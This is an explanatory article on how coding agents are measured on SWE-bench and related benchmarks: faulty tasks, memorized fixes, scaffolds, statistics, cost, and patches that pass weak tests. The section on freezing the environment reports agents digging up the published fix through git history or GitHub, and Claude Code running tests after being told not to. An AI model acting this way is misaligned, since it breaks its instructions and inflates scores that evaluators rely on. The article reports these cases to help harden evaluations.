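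Mao and colleagues compare tree search with independent attempts. Their program branches only at steps where the model is unsure which tool to use, which it measures by entropy. Entropy is close to zero when one tool is almost certain and highest when several are equally likely. When the program branches, it samples four continuations, and a small judging model scores them. The measure ignores uncertainty about what to write, so the program doesn't branch when the model is sure to edit a file but unsure how to edit it.

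With the open model GLM-4.6, four candidates from the tree included a correct patch on 77.4% of Verified tasks, compared with 73.4% for four independent attempts and 76.6% for eight. The tree also used 28% fewer tokens on average. With the same selector choosing the final patch, the four tree candidates resolved 73.8% of tasks and the four independent attempts resolved 66.4%, barely more than the 65.8% for a single run. For Kimi-K2, the gap between the two methods was only 1.8 points.

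### How well selectors choose

The choice matters only when some candidates are right and others are wrong. The last column of this table shows how often the selector was right on those tasks, calculated from the published figures for SWE-bench Verified.

| Candidates | All right | At least one right | Random choice | Selector's choice | Selector right when candidates disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
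| Three Claude attempts (*Trae Agent*) | 50.6% | 70.0% | 61.3% | 66.4% | 81% |
| One attempt by each of three models (*Trae Agent*) | 38.0% | 73.4% | 56.3% | 65.7% | 78% |
| Eight Qwen attempts (Bahrami and colleagues) | 46.8% | 81.6% | 67.7% | 74.8% | 80% |
| Four leaderboard systems (He and colleagues) | 70.2% | 87.0% | 79.2% | 84.2% | 83% |

A random choice would have been right on 52% to 60% of the tasks in the last column. These selectors do much better, but they still get about one in five wrong, even though their methods differ considerably.

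Adding candidates brings in new correct patches, but it also reduces the number of tasks where every patch is correct and the selector can't choose wrongly. When He and colleagues went from four systems to six, the share of tasks with at least one correct patch rose from 87.0% to 88.0%, while the share where every patch was correct fell from 70.2% to 66.8%. The share solved after selection fell from 84.2% to 83.4%. That difference is four tasks and could be chance, but the two extra systems didn't improve the result.

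*Beyond Localization* (2026) also finds that, in three systems that already had the bug's location, the first five patches provided about 87% of the gain available from further sampling. The best selector for each system still fell 1.3 to 2.0 points short of what those five patches made possible.

### A second attempt or a longer first one

The gain from a second attempt depends on the task. Let `p` be the chance that one attempt succeeds, and `s` the chance that the selector picks the right patch when exactly one of the two is right. If the attempts on a given task are independent, then:

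```
gain from a second attempt = p × (1 − p) × (2s − 1)
```

With `s` at 0.8, a second attempt adds 15 percentage points to the success rate on a task that the agent solves half the time, but less than 3 on a task that it solves 95% or 5% of the time. With `s` at 0.5, the selector does no better than chance and the second attempt adds nothing.

Later attempts add far fewer solved tasks than the first. In the experiment by Bahrami and colleagues, one run of the benchmark took 500 attempts and solved about 339 tasks, or 1.5 attempts per solved task. The other seven runs took 3,500 attempts and added about 35 tasks, or 100 attempts per added task. The selector also ran test suites 21,635 times. The researchers estimate that a perfect selector could have matched the result with just over two attempts per task.

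Some researchers suggest making fewer attempts on easy tasks, though they haven't tested this. Nobody knows in advance which tasks are easy, but a scaffold could make two attempts and continue only if the patches differ. It would stop too early if both attempts made the same mistake.

When a limit cuts a run off, allowing a longer run helps. A fresh attempt under the same limit, such as the spending cap that stopped most of SWE-agent's runs with Qwen, would probably be cut off too. Raising a limit also adds fairly little to total spending, because only the long runs use the extra allowance. Of the tasks that Bahrami and colleagues solved, 90% took at most 820 model calls and 99% took at most 1,547.

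Raising the limit doesn't help if the agent has already submitted a patch that it takes to be correct. In all 495 recorded runs behind the final patches, the agent submitted by itself, and 91% of the unresolved tasks had a patch that applied cleanly but didn't fix the bug. Telling the agent to keep revising doesn't help much either. Ahmed and colleagues tried repeated revisions and gained few tasks overall. A fresh attempt may at least interpret the issue differently.

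A team should also compare the price of several attempts with the price of one attempt by a stronger model. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 90.0% on a sample of SWE-bench Verified, higher than any selector in the table scored on the full set. Repeated attempts make most sense for a team that has to run a smaller model on its own machines, or that already uses the strongest model it can get.

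## Measuring an agent on a benchmark

Claude Opus 4.8's 90.0% and the selectors' 66% to 84% came from different scaffolds, budgets and numbers of tasks, so even that comparison is loose. A careful comparison of agents takes seven steps:

1. Pick the tasks before seeing any agent's results.
2. Freeze the environment. Each project goes into a container, a sealed and disposable copy of a computer system, with exact versions of everything it needs.
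3. Close off the answers, so that an agent cannot look up the fix the developers published.
4. Fix the budget of steps, tokens, money and time.
5. Run every agent on every task, several times if possible.
6. Score each patch by running the hidden tests in a clean copy of the project.
7. Compare the agents task by task, and report what each solved task cost.

Most published scores come from the SWE-bench family, and each step has gone wrong there at least once.

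### Where the tasks come from

SWE-bench draws its tasks from pull requests, which are proposed changes that developers review before merging. It includes only those that resolved an issue and came with new tests. Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, counts 850 tasks from Django and 386 from SymPy, so two projects supply more than half of the full set. Later benchmarks use a subset of these tasks or apply the same idea to other code.

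| Set | Tasks | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 2,294 | Issues from 12 Python projects |
| Lite | 300 | A subset that costs less to run |
| Verified | 500 | A subset that software engineers vetted |
| Multilingual | 300 | Issues from 42 projects in nine programming languages |
| Multimodal | 480 | Issues that include images |
| Pro | 1,865 | Bug fixes and new features from 41 projects |

OpenAI and the benchmark's creators made Verified in 2024 because many of the original tasks were unfair. Some issues were too vague to specify one solution, some tests rejected correct fixes, and some tests failed for reasons such as the wrong Python version. Three engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and 500 were included in Verified.

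Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, built Pro to be harder and to stay out of models' training data. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* describes how engineers first built a working environment for each project. A program then searched the project's history for pairs of consecutive versions where new tests failed on the earlier one and passed on the later one. Finally, people rewrote the scattered notes around each change into a problem statement and a list of requirements. This was meant to clarify vague issues, which Verified leaves out. The average gold patch changes 107 lines in 4.1 files.

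SWE-bench Pro has 731 public tasks from open-source projects under licences such as the GPL, which requires anyone who distributes the code to share it on the same terms. Scale AI expected this to discourage companies from training on it. Another 276 tasks come from the private code of 18 startups, and Scale AI is holding back the other 858. GPT-5 solved 23.1% of the public tasks and 14.9% of the private ones, while Claude Opus 4.1 solved 22.7% and 17.8%. Scale Labs sees the drop as a sign of how well models handle unfamiliar code, but the startups' tasks may be harder.

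Benchmarks can also avoid overlap with training data by adding new tasks, since a model cannot have memorized a fix that developers wrote after its training ended. SWE-rebench, run by the cloud company Nebius, and SWE-bench-Live, which researchers at Microsoft started, both use automated pipelines to turn recent GitHub issues into tasks. These tasks get less human checking, and scores from different months are based on different tasks. In one round of SWE-rebench, Gemini 3 Flash Preview scored 57.6% and the larger Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 56.5%.

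Scores on the fixed sets are far higher. Anthropic's June results on Verified were 95.5% for Claude Mythos 5 and 95.0% for Claude Fable 5, according to a table in R&D World (2026). On Pro, Anthropic reported 89.9% for Claude Opus 5.5 in October and 93.0% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November, according to *SWE-bench Pro*, LLM Reference's page of published scores. These scores are less informative than they appear because both sets turned out to contain a large share of faulty tasks.

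### The audit of Verified

In February 2026, OpenAI reported an audit of the 138 Verified tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently over 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they raised. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks (about 82).

In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required implementation details that a correct fix need not have. In `pylint-dev__pylint-4551`, for example, the agent must make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The developers wrote a helper function called `get_annotation`, and their tests import it by name, although the issue never mentions it. If an agent solves the problem with a differently named function, it fails because the import crashes before any test runs.

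In another 18.8%, the tests covered behaviour that the task description left out. The SymPy task `sympy__sympy-18199` comes from a pull request that fixed three separate issues with one function, `nthroot_mod`. The task description covers only the third, a missing root at zero. Models often fixed that correctly and then failed the tests for the other two. The remaining 5.1% had assorted faults.

The audit covered only tasks that o3 often failed, so the 59.4% rate does not apply to the whole set. But the 82 faulty tasks it found make up 16.4% of the 500, so the rate for the whole set is at least that high. The research group Epoch AI had earlier estimated 5% to 10%.

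OpenAI said these faults make a task extremely difficult or impossible. Yet Mythos 5 scored 95.5%, which leaves only about 22 failures, so it must have passed at least 59 of the 82 tasks. Memorization is probably part of the reason.

### Answers in the training data

OpenAI first noticed contamination in its own models when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. The tests for one of them, `django__django-14725`, require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue does not clearly ask for. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added a parameter with that name around version 4.1.

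To look for more signs of memorization, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about every SWE-bench Verified task. GPT-5 had the task's description, gold patch and tests, and 15 turns to elicit what the other model had memorized. One judging model graded the answers, and another checked that GPT-5 had not revealed the solution. People then read the worst cases.

All three models had memorized something. GPT-5.2 produced the right condition for a Django login fix after seeing a fragment of the issue's title. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment that one patch had deleted. Gemini 3 Flash recited the username fix during the same probing.

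Gemini reproduced the bug report less accurately than the patch. In its version, Grosse recommends a pattern that starts with `^` and ends with `\Z`, but he had suggested `\A` and `\Z`. The model apparently mixed part of the merged fix into the report. Systems A and B both submitted `\A` and `\Z`, so they seem to have worked from Grosse's text. If they had recited the merged fix, they would have kept the `^`.

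Getting an answer out of a model by probing it doesn't show that the model uses that answer in an ordinary run. The `edit_only` case is better evidence, because the recollection came up while the model was working on the task. OpenAI also found that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen in training. The company urged developers to switch to Pro, where its probing found fewer and milder cases and no complete gold patch.

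### The audit of Pro

That recommendation lasted five months. The best score on Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported an audit of all of them.

An automated filter read the task descriptions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. OpenAI then reviewed the 286 in two separate ways. In one, agents based on its Codex tool investigated each task inside its repository, and a researcher made the final decision. This route found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five engineers reviewed each task, and this route found 249, or 34.1%. Both reviews found faults of four kinds:

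- tests that insist on details the description does not give;
- descriptions that leave out requirements which the tests check;
- tests that cover too little, so that an incomplete fix passes;
- descriptions that point towards the wrong behaviour.

OpenAI put the share of broken tasks at about 30% and withdrew its recommendation.

OpenAI was not neutral, since its GPT-5.6 scored 64.6% on Pro and Anthropic's best model had scored 80.3%. But OpenAI had urged other developers to adopt Pro, and the engineers found more faults than the agent-assisted review did. No flagged task had "not broken" as the engineers' most common label. Nobody rechecked the tasks that the filter missed, so the true number of broken tasks could be higher.

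The audit changes what 80.3% means. On 731 tasks, that score is 587 passes and 144 failures. Even if every one of the 144 failures fell on a broken task, the model must have passed the rest of the broken ones:

```
passes on broken tasks ≥ broken tasks − failures

200 − 144 = 56
249 − 144 = 105
```

So at least a tenth to a fifth of the passes came from tasks that OpenAI considers broken. A model that solved every sound task and no broken one would score 72.6% by the first count and 65.9% by the second. If Anthropic's 93.0% refers to the same public tasks, Fable 5.2 passed at least 149 of the 200 broken tasks, or 198 of the 249.

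A broken task is easy to pass when its tests cover too little. The next section discusses whether patches that pass such tests are actually right. But weak tests cannot account for all of the passes. For about 69 tasks, or 9.4% of the benchmark, the engineers chose this fault more often than any other. Even if the model passed all of these, at least 36 of its 105 passes came from tasks with a different main fault, and most of those other faults should have made passing harder.

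A task can also be broken but still possible to pass. An engineer who reads the pylint issue can't know that the tests require the name `get_annotation`, but a model trained on a lot of similar code may well choose it by guessing the developers' habits. A model may also remember the fix, or find it during the run if the environment allows that. The score doesn't show which of these happened.

Corrected versions have followed, including *SWE-Bench Pro V2* and a set that Alibaba's Qwen team repaired for its own tests. Two scores labelled "SWE-bench Pro" may therefore come from different tasks.

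### Freezing the environment and hiding the fix

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives a checklist based on past mistakes. A benchmark should clear everything left over from one task before starting the next, and it should not depend on websites that change. Its builders should run a reference solution on every task to confirm that the task can be solved. They should also investigate odd results, because an agent that fails the easy tasks and passes the hard ones has probably found a shortcut.

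Two quick trials can check a repair benchmark before any agent runs. Submitting the gold patch should pass every task, and submitting an empty patch should pass none. The second trial is useful because empty submissions can pass some benchmarks' tasks. On τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, a program that returned nothing scored 38%.

Reference runs usually expose a few tasks that do not work on a particular set of machines. According to its *SWE-bench Verified* page, Epoch AI runs 484 of the 500 tasks because the other 16 need network access or clash with their own listed dependencies. OpenAI ran 477 for GPT-5, and Anthropic ran 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Dropping 16 tasks can change a score by at most 3.2 percentage points, and usually by far less, since agents had already solved 11 of the 16 in other runs.

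Hiding the fix takes more care, because SWE-bench tasks come from public projects that have since corrected the bug. A copy of Django's repository normally includes its whole history, and if that history runs past the date of the issue, it contains the corrected validator. Django's current code is also on GitHub. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, found agents using both routes when it set up its own SWE-Bench Pro evaluation. Its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes the changes it made in response. The software now replaces the history with a single initial commit, restores the original only for scoring, and blocks GitHub's addresses. SWE-agent's original setup had only reset the files to the right version and left the history in place.

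CAIS warns that its fixes may not be complete. If only listed addresses are blocked, the agent can still reach copies of the solution elsewhere. For example, the corrected validator is in Debian's archive and in any recent Django release that the agent might install as a package. Epoch AI deletes all history after the issue and gives the container no network access. This is safer, but every dependency must be installed beforehand.

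Telling an agent not to look at the answer is a weak safeguard, since Claude Code kept trying to run tests after Lin and colleagues had told it not to. Reading the trajectories afterwards is a useful second check. The developers of Ornith, an open model, publish a Pro score that counts any solution obtained by such tricks as a failure.

### Scaffold, budget and machines

A benchmark score reflects how a model performs in a particular scaffold with particular limits. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 have each been tested on Pro with several combinations of scaffold and limits.

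| Who ran the test | Scaffold | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAIS | Terminus-2, shell only | 50.5% | 56.7% |
| CAIS | Codex | 54.7% | – |
| Scale Labs | mini-SWE-agent, shell only | 59.1% | 51.9% |
| The model's developer | Developer's choice | 57.7% | 53.4% |

Claude leads by six points in one shell-only scaffold and trails by seven in the other, so the apparent winner depends on which row you read. The scaffold may not be the only reason, because the limits and the protection against leaked answers may also have differed.

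Smaller models can be more sensitive to the harness they run in. GPT-5.4 nano, the smallest of its family, scored 37.4% in Terminus-2 and 52.1% in Codex, which OpenAI designed for its own models. It was a point behind GPT-5.4 mini in Terminus-2 but ahead of it in Codex.

Evaluators who want to compare models therefore tend to give them all the same plain scaffold. The official SWE-bench site has a view of Verified in which every model runs in mini-SWE-agent, separate from the main leaderboard, where simple loops compete with systems that make many attempts. Vals AI, an evaluation company that has since archived its SWE-bench leaderboard, also gave models only a shell. This is fair in that every model gets the same tools, but it penalizes a model that learned to work with different ones. Mistral's score, for example, fell from 68.6% to 45.4% without file tools. A team choosing an agent should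 test each model in the scaffold the team would use.

Limits on turns and cost matter as much. GPT-5 led the Pro leaderboard at launch with 23.3%, and a later entry for it at high reasoning effort scored 41.8%. Scale Labs capped some entries at 50 turns and a fixed cost, and let others run for 250 turns with no cost limit. The change in limits probably explains much of the difference, though the reasoning setting may have contributed. On SWE-rebench, high reasoning effort alone nearly doubled the success rate of the open model GPT-OSS-120B. The rise from 23.3% to 80.3% on Pro in eight months may therefore come partly from changes in how people ran the test.

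Epoch AI limits each run to two million tokens of fresh text and 20 million tokens reread at the discounted rate, and has seen only runaway runs reach these limits. An agent that reaches one must submit whatever work it has. CAIS gives each task eight processors, 16 gigabytes of memory and 100 minutes. On a slower machine, the same time limit would cut off more runs and lower the score, even with the same agent.

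The evaluation setup should be reported with the score and given a version number. When Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, environments and token limits together in February 2026, scores rose significantly. It reran key models and removed the older results from its default chart.

### How large a difference has to be

An agent's score on 500 tasks is an estimate of how it would do on the much larger supply of similar bugs. The usual 95% margin of error is:

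```
margin = 1.96 × sqrt(p × (1 − p) / n)
```

Here `p` is the score as a fraction and `n` is the number of tasks. For a score of 80% on 500 tasks, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.16 / 500) = 0.035, or 3.5 points either way. A score of 50% on the 300 tasks of Lite has a margin of 5.7 points. Scale Labs reports 59.1% ± 3.56 for GPT-5.4 on 731 tasks, which agrees with the formula.

The formula assumes that the tasks are independent, but they are not fully independent. An agent that handles Django code well does better on hundreds of tasks at once, so the real uncertainty is larger. The margin also doesn't account for faulty tests or memorized answers, which bias the score in one direction regardless of the number of tasks.

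Running an agent repeatedly on the same tasks doesn't replace having more tasks. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) tests agents on private company code, which removes the problem of published fixes, but it has only ten tasks. Each of eight configurations ran eight times on each task, for 640 scored runs in total. The top score was 38.8%. Its margin of error would be about 11 points if the 80 runs behind it were independent, and 30 points if the eight runs on each task always agreed, because there would then be only ten independent observations. The actual margin is somewhere between these two figures.

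Checking whether margins of error overlap is a common but mistaken way to compare two agents that attempted the same tasks. Suppose agent A resolves 400 of 500 tasks and agent B resolves 385. If the results are treated as two separate samples, the difference of 3 percentage points has a margin of error of about 5, so it could easily be chance. But both agents solve or both fail most of the tasks, and only the tasks where their results differ help show which agent is better. Here are two ways the same totals could arise.

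| Outcome | Agents mostly agree | Agents often disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Both resolve the task | 370 | 325 |
| Only A resolves it | 30 | 75 |
| Only B resolves it | 15 | 60 |
| Neither resolves it | 85 | 40 |

McNemar's test, a standard test for paired results, uses only the two middle rows:

```
statistic = (only A − only B)² / (only A + only B)
```

Two equally good agents would produce a value above 3.84 only about 5% of the time. In the first column the value is 15² / 45 = 5.0, which is good evidence that A is better. In the second it is 15² / 135 = 1.7, which is below the threshold. Nobody can run this test from two leaderboard percentages alone, so evaluators need to publish the verdict on every task.

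An agent's score from a single run also depends partly on luck. With several runs, evaluators usually compute the difference between two agents' success rates on each task, then draw 500 tasks at random, with repeats allowed, thousands of times. The spread of the average difference across those draws gives its margin of error. Anthropic averages five runs for its Pro scores, which removes much of the luck but does not reduce the uncertainty from the choice of tasks.

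### What a solved task costs

The average price of a run flatters an agent that fails cheaply. Dividing it by the success rate gives the cost per solved task:

```
cost per solved task = average cost per attempt / success rate
```

With Claude Haiku 4.5, Agentless and mini-SWE-agent cost about the same per run, at $0.31 and $0.29. Agentless solved 29.0% of tasks and mini-SWE-agent solved 56.0%, so a solved task cost $1.07 with Agentless and $0.52 with mini-SWE-agent. Cost per solved task should always appear beside the success rate, because a weak model that solves only the easiest bugs can have a very low cost per solved task.

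Evaluators disagree on what to include in the cost of a run. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), a benchmark that grades patches by more than tests, reports the average cost at list prices, after public discounts. Snorkel AI (2026) counts only the text the model writes, and puts GPT-5.6 Sol at $0.99 per task and Claude Fable 5 at $2.98. Princeton University's *SWE-bench Verified Mini* leaderboard ignores the discount for text the model has recently read.

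The discount on reread tokens is now large. According to Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million tokens of new input and $0.20 per million tokens reread. Rereading three million tokens over a run therefore costs $0.60, but a calculation that ignores the discount would give $24. Publishing the counts of new, reread and written tokens lets readers apply their own prices, even if their machines don't reuse earlier computation.

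Per-token price is also a poor guide to which model is cheaper for a job. Claude Opus 5.5 costs half as much per token as Fable 5.2. But Franzen reports that on FrontierCode 2.0, Opus at its maximum effort setting averaged $12.82 per task, while Fable at a lower setting reached nearly the same score for $6.72. At its own maximum, Fable cost $44.70 per task and scored lower than at the setting just below. A single score and cost for each model would hide these differences, so an evaluator should run each model at several effort settings and plot score against cost.

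## Judging whether a patch that passes is right

Researchers in automated repair have known about overfitting patches for over a decade. They call any patch that passes the available tests "plausible" and reserve "correct" for one that fixes the bug. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) cites two 2015 studies of plausible patches. Martinez and colleagues read 84 of them for Defects4J bugs and judged only 11 correct. Qi and colleagues found that most of those they examined had the same effect as deleting the feature that misbehaved, which passes the tests as long as no other test depends on that feature.

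Those early systems could keep trying until the tests passed. An agent on SWE-bench can't, because the tests are hidden, and its wrong patches pass because those tests check too little. Developers wrote the tests to confirm one particular fix, so they also sometimes fail a different but correct fix, as OpenAI found in its audits.

Newer models still produce such patches. Cai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?*, had three models repair Defects4J bugs, checked 812 of the repairs by hand and found 72.7% of them flawed. Some of the flawed patches had passed every test, but others had failed, so the figure is not a rate of overfitting. In 45.9% of the flawed repairs, the model had attributed the bug to the wrong part of the code, which was the most common cause.

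### Running the tests that the benchmark skips

The easiest check is to run tests that already exist. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developers changed in their own fix, so a patch can break something that another test file covers and still count as resolved. Wang and colleagues took 877 passing patches by three agents on SWE-bench Verified and ran every test file in each project, ignoring unreliable tests and tests of code layout.

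On average, 7.8% of the patches failed a test that the gold patch passed, and the agents' scores fell by 3.8 to 5.2 points. One of these patches changed how Django encodes session data in an older format. It passed SWE-bench's tests but failed a test of the matching decoding function, in a test file that SWE-bench did not run.

### Comparing a patch with the developers' fix

A patch can also pass all the developers' tests and behave differently from their fix in ways that no test covers. Wang and colleagues built a tool called PatchDiff to find these differences:

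1. It drops any patch that is identical to the gold patch apart from comments.
2. It runs the project's tests with each patch and records which functions call which. It then picks up to ten functions that the tests call directly and that lead to the changed code.
3. For each function, GPT-4o mini reads both patches and writes tests meant to pass with one and fail with the other. The model can try twice to correct a test that fails with both.
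4. It runs each test 20 times with each patch. It keeps a test only if it always passes with one patch and fails at least once with the other.

PatchDiff found a difference for 260 of the 877 patches, or 29.6%.

A patch that behaves differently from the project's own fix isn't necessarily wrong, because an issue rarely specifies every detail. Suppose an agent fixed the username bug by leaving the pattern alone and adding a separate check for newlines, with its own error message. A test of the message would distinguish this patch from Django's fix, but Grosse's report doesn't specify any particular wording.

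Wang and colleagues therefore judged a sample of 77 of the 260 patches by hand. They found 22 wrong and four correct, and could not decide on the other 51. One wrong patch was for a bug in SymPy's `Point2D`, which is meant to reject imaginary coordinates but in one mode rejected ordinary ones too. The agent's patch skipped the check in that mode, which removed the reported error but also allowed imaginary coordinates.

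One undecided case involved a crash when saving a figure in matplotlib, a plotting library. The reloaded figure keeps its canvas, the object it is drawn on, with the developers' fix but not with the agent's patch. It is unclear from the issue which behaviour is right.

Of the 22 wrong patches, 11 fixed the reported bug but broke something else, and six fixed it for only some inputs. Eight of the 22 were wrong because of a change that had no counterpart in the gold patch, so extra edits are a reason for suspicion.

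If the rate of 22 in 77 holds for all 260 patches, about 74 of them are wrong. Adding the 23 that only the full test run had caught brings the total to about 97 of 877, or 11%. That would lower the agents' average score by about six points (the paper gives 6.2 in its abstract and 6.4 in its body). This estimate counts every undecided patch as correct, and counting them all as wrong would raise the share to about 31%. GPT-4o mini is a weak model by current standards and probably missed some differences.

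### Strengthening the tests

Each of PatchDiff's tests targets one patch, but tests added to the benchmark can also check every later patch. In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write extra tests for SWE-bench Lite and Verified and ran them on patches that already counted as resolved. Two of the researchers examined each case where an agent's patch and the gold patch gave different results.

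Researchers found 36 tasks with weak tests. One task was to make a curve-fitting function in seaborn, a plotting library, handle missing data. The original test left gaps in both the x and y values. One agent's patch removed the gaps from each list separately and then raised an error if the lists had different lengths, which can happen when only one has a gap.

SWE-bench's software also misread some test logs, for example when a test's entry ran over two lines. The new tests and a corrected log reader together exposed 345 wrong patches that the benchmark had counted as passing.

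Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, went further and searched for weaknesses in the tests by trying to defeat them:

1. GPT-5 writes new tests for the issue, then rewrites any that depend on details of the gold patch, such as the exact text of an error.
2. A program finds lines that are related to the fix but that no test runs, and the model writes tests for them.
3. The model writes variations on the gold patch that pass the original tests. Three models vote on whether each variation is equivalent to the gold patch.
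4. If a wrong variation passes the new tests, the model adds a test that rejects it. If an equivalent one fails, the model loosens the test responsible.

Zhu and colleagues recommend measuring the quality of tests, for instance by coverage, the share of the code that the tests run. Coverage helped only a little here. A test can run a faulty line without checking what the line produces. The tests from step 1 caught at least one wrong patch on 190 of the 500 Verified tasks. Step 2 raised this to 198, and the deliberately wrong patches raised it to 251.

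The final tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of the 11,041 previously passing patches from the 30 leading agents. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it from first place to fifth. Scores fell by an average of 16.5 points on 150 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, compared with 14.6 on Verified, so Pro, the harder benchmark, did not have better tests.

The researchers examined 100 of the patches that only the stronger tests rejected and found wrong logic in 47. Another 35 were incomplete, handling the main case but missing others. Most of the rest had smaller faults, such as a wrong data type or a mistake at the edge of a range.

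Stronger tests can also be too strict. The new tests were too closely tied to the gold patch on 53 of the 500 tasks, and the researchers corrected those tests before counting the 2,184 rejections. Without those 53 tasks, there were 1,683 rejections, or 15%.

Even a fair test can check more than the issue requires. One Django issue was a request to pass a PostgreSQL password through an environment variable, which in Python must be text. The gold patch converts the password to text, but 25 agents' patches don't, so they fail if someone has stored the password as a number. This is a real weakness, but the request was only about how to pass the password. Wang and colleagues might have left such a case undecided, whereas SWE-ABS follows the gold patch. That difference probably explains part of the gap between Wang and colleagues' 11% and SWE-ABS's 20%, along with SWE-ABS's stronger test-writing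 model and different set of agents.

### Asking maintainers

PatchDiff, UTBoost and SWE-ABS all need a gold patch, so they can correct a benchmark but can't judge a fix for an open bug. A project's maintainer can judge such a fix, and also considers whether the code is good enough to keep.

METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had four maintainers from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest review 296 agent patches for 95 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The patches came from GPT-5 and four Claude models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 265 of the patches had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers worked on GitHub, as they normally would, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each patch. They either accepted the patch or requested changes, and gave their main reason.

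They also reviewed 47 gold patches, which the projects had merged years earlier, and accepted only 68% of them. METR used this figure to adjust the agents' results:

```
adjusted score = share of tasks with an accepted patch / 0.68
```

A model whose patches the maintainers would accept on 34% of tasks therefore gets an adjusted score of 50%. On average, the adjusted scores were 24.2 percentage points below the benchmark's own scores, and the unadjusted scores were 34.9 points below. METR concludes that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that pass, even after allowing for noise in the maintainers' decisions.

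Some patches that passed the tests failed to fix the issue or broke other code. Others worked but were wordy or ignored the project's standards. Most of the improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in code quality, where GPT-5 did much worse than the Claude models.

In the study, METR removed the agents' leftover debugging files and told the maintainers not to require tests, both of which favored the agents. But the agents were at a disadvantage because they could not revise a patch after review, as human contributors usually can. METR does not claim that the agents were incapable of producing patches that could be merged, and it expects that better prompting would solve many of the problems.

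The 68% figure is also hard to interpret because maintainers may be inconsistent, or standards may have changed since the projects merged those fixes. Dividing by it assumes that the same noise affects agents' patches equally. The maintainers may also have recognized some of the old fixes. The study covers three of the benchmark's 12 projects, and the models are now more than a year old. METR found signs that maintainers' acceptance rises more slowly than benchmark scores, but the evidence is weak and mostly disappears when only the best model at each point in time is counted.

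### Grading by rubric

Reviewing every patch by hand is too slow for a benchmark. An expert can instead write a rubric, a list of criteria that can be reused to judge any number of patches.

Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, built 100 tasks with engineers from the freelance network Toptal. Each task has criteria whose weights add up to 1, and nearly all of them are automatic checks of behaviour. Some criteria are blockers, which cap the score if they fail. Fourteen tasks also have gates, conditions that reduce the score to zero:

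```
any gate fails:      score = 0
a blocker fails:     score = min(weighted sum, cap)
otherwise:           score = weighted sum
```

For the username bug, a rubric might give 0.4 for rejecting the newline in the plain-English class, 0.4 for rejecting it in the any-script class and 0.2 for still accepting `alice`. Suppose the any-script criterion is a blocker that caps the score at 0.5 if it isn't met. A patch that fixes only the plain-English class would then score 0.5 instead of 0.6. If the agent had also edited Django's existing tests, a gate could reduce the score to 0.

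The researchers checked each rubric before using it. The reference solution had to score 1, and both the untouched code and a change that only added comments had to score 0. For 35 tasks, they also confirmed that a different correct solution passed.

Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest average score, 67.3%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 63.7%, though the difference could be chance. Only 26.6% of Opus's runs earned full credit, so its average mostly reflects partly finished work. The researchers reran attempts that reached a step or output limit instead of counting them as failures. They did this for 27 of Opus's runs, which may have raised its score slightly.

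Two other benchmarks give more weight to how the code is written. For FrontierCode, Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, had open-source maintainers spend over 40 hours on each task. The criteria cover correctness, test quality, scope and style (Cognition, *Introducing FrontierCode*), and the grading combines hidden tests with the maintainers' rubric (Epoch AI, *FrontierCode 1.1*). Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* counts only "tasteful solves", which must pass the tests and meet several quality standards.

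| | ExpertCrowd-SWE | FrontierCode 2.0 | Senior SWE-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Gates on some tasks, for example against changing existing tests | Maintainers' criteria for keeping to the task | A limit on bloat |
| Style | Hardly scored; a model judges criteria worth 0.85% of the total weight | Project conventions and the quality of the agent's own tests | Minimum marks for taste and for following the project's practice |
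| Unstated requirements | Allowed if the agent can discover them in the repository | "Thoroughness" criteria | Short, chat-like requests; tests can cover unstated practices |
| Best score | 67.3% (Claude Opus 5.5, October 2026) | 45.5% (Claude Opus 5.5, October 2026) | 24.0% (Claude Opus 4.8, July 2026) |

In FrontierCode 2.0, Cognition uses "thoroughness" for conditions that an agent should be able to infer from the request and the code. For example, if the request describes a bug in one place and the same bug exists in a similar place nearby, as with the username bug's two classes, the agent should also fix it there. A solution that fails a blocking criterion scores 0, which is stricter than ExpertCrowd-SWE's cap.

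To avoid rejecting a fix because it doesn't use a particular function name, Senior SWE-Bench has an agent follow experts' instructions to write behavioural tests that suit each submitted solution. But the verdict then depends on how well that agent tests.

These scores don't measure bug fixing alone, because all three benchmarks include new features or other substantial changes. The median reference solution in ExpertCrowd-SWE changes 471 lines, while the gold patches in METR's sample changed about 17 on average. *sudo L7* (2026), another rubric-graded benchmark, labels only six of its 60 tasks as bug reports with evidence. A score of 45.5% on FrontierCode therefore doesn't mean the model would fail on more than half of ordinary bugs.

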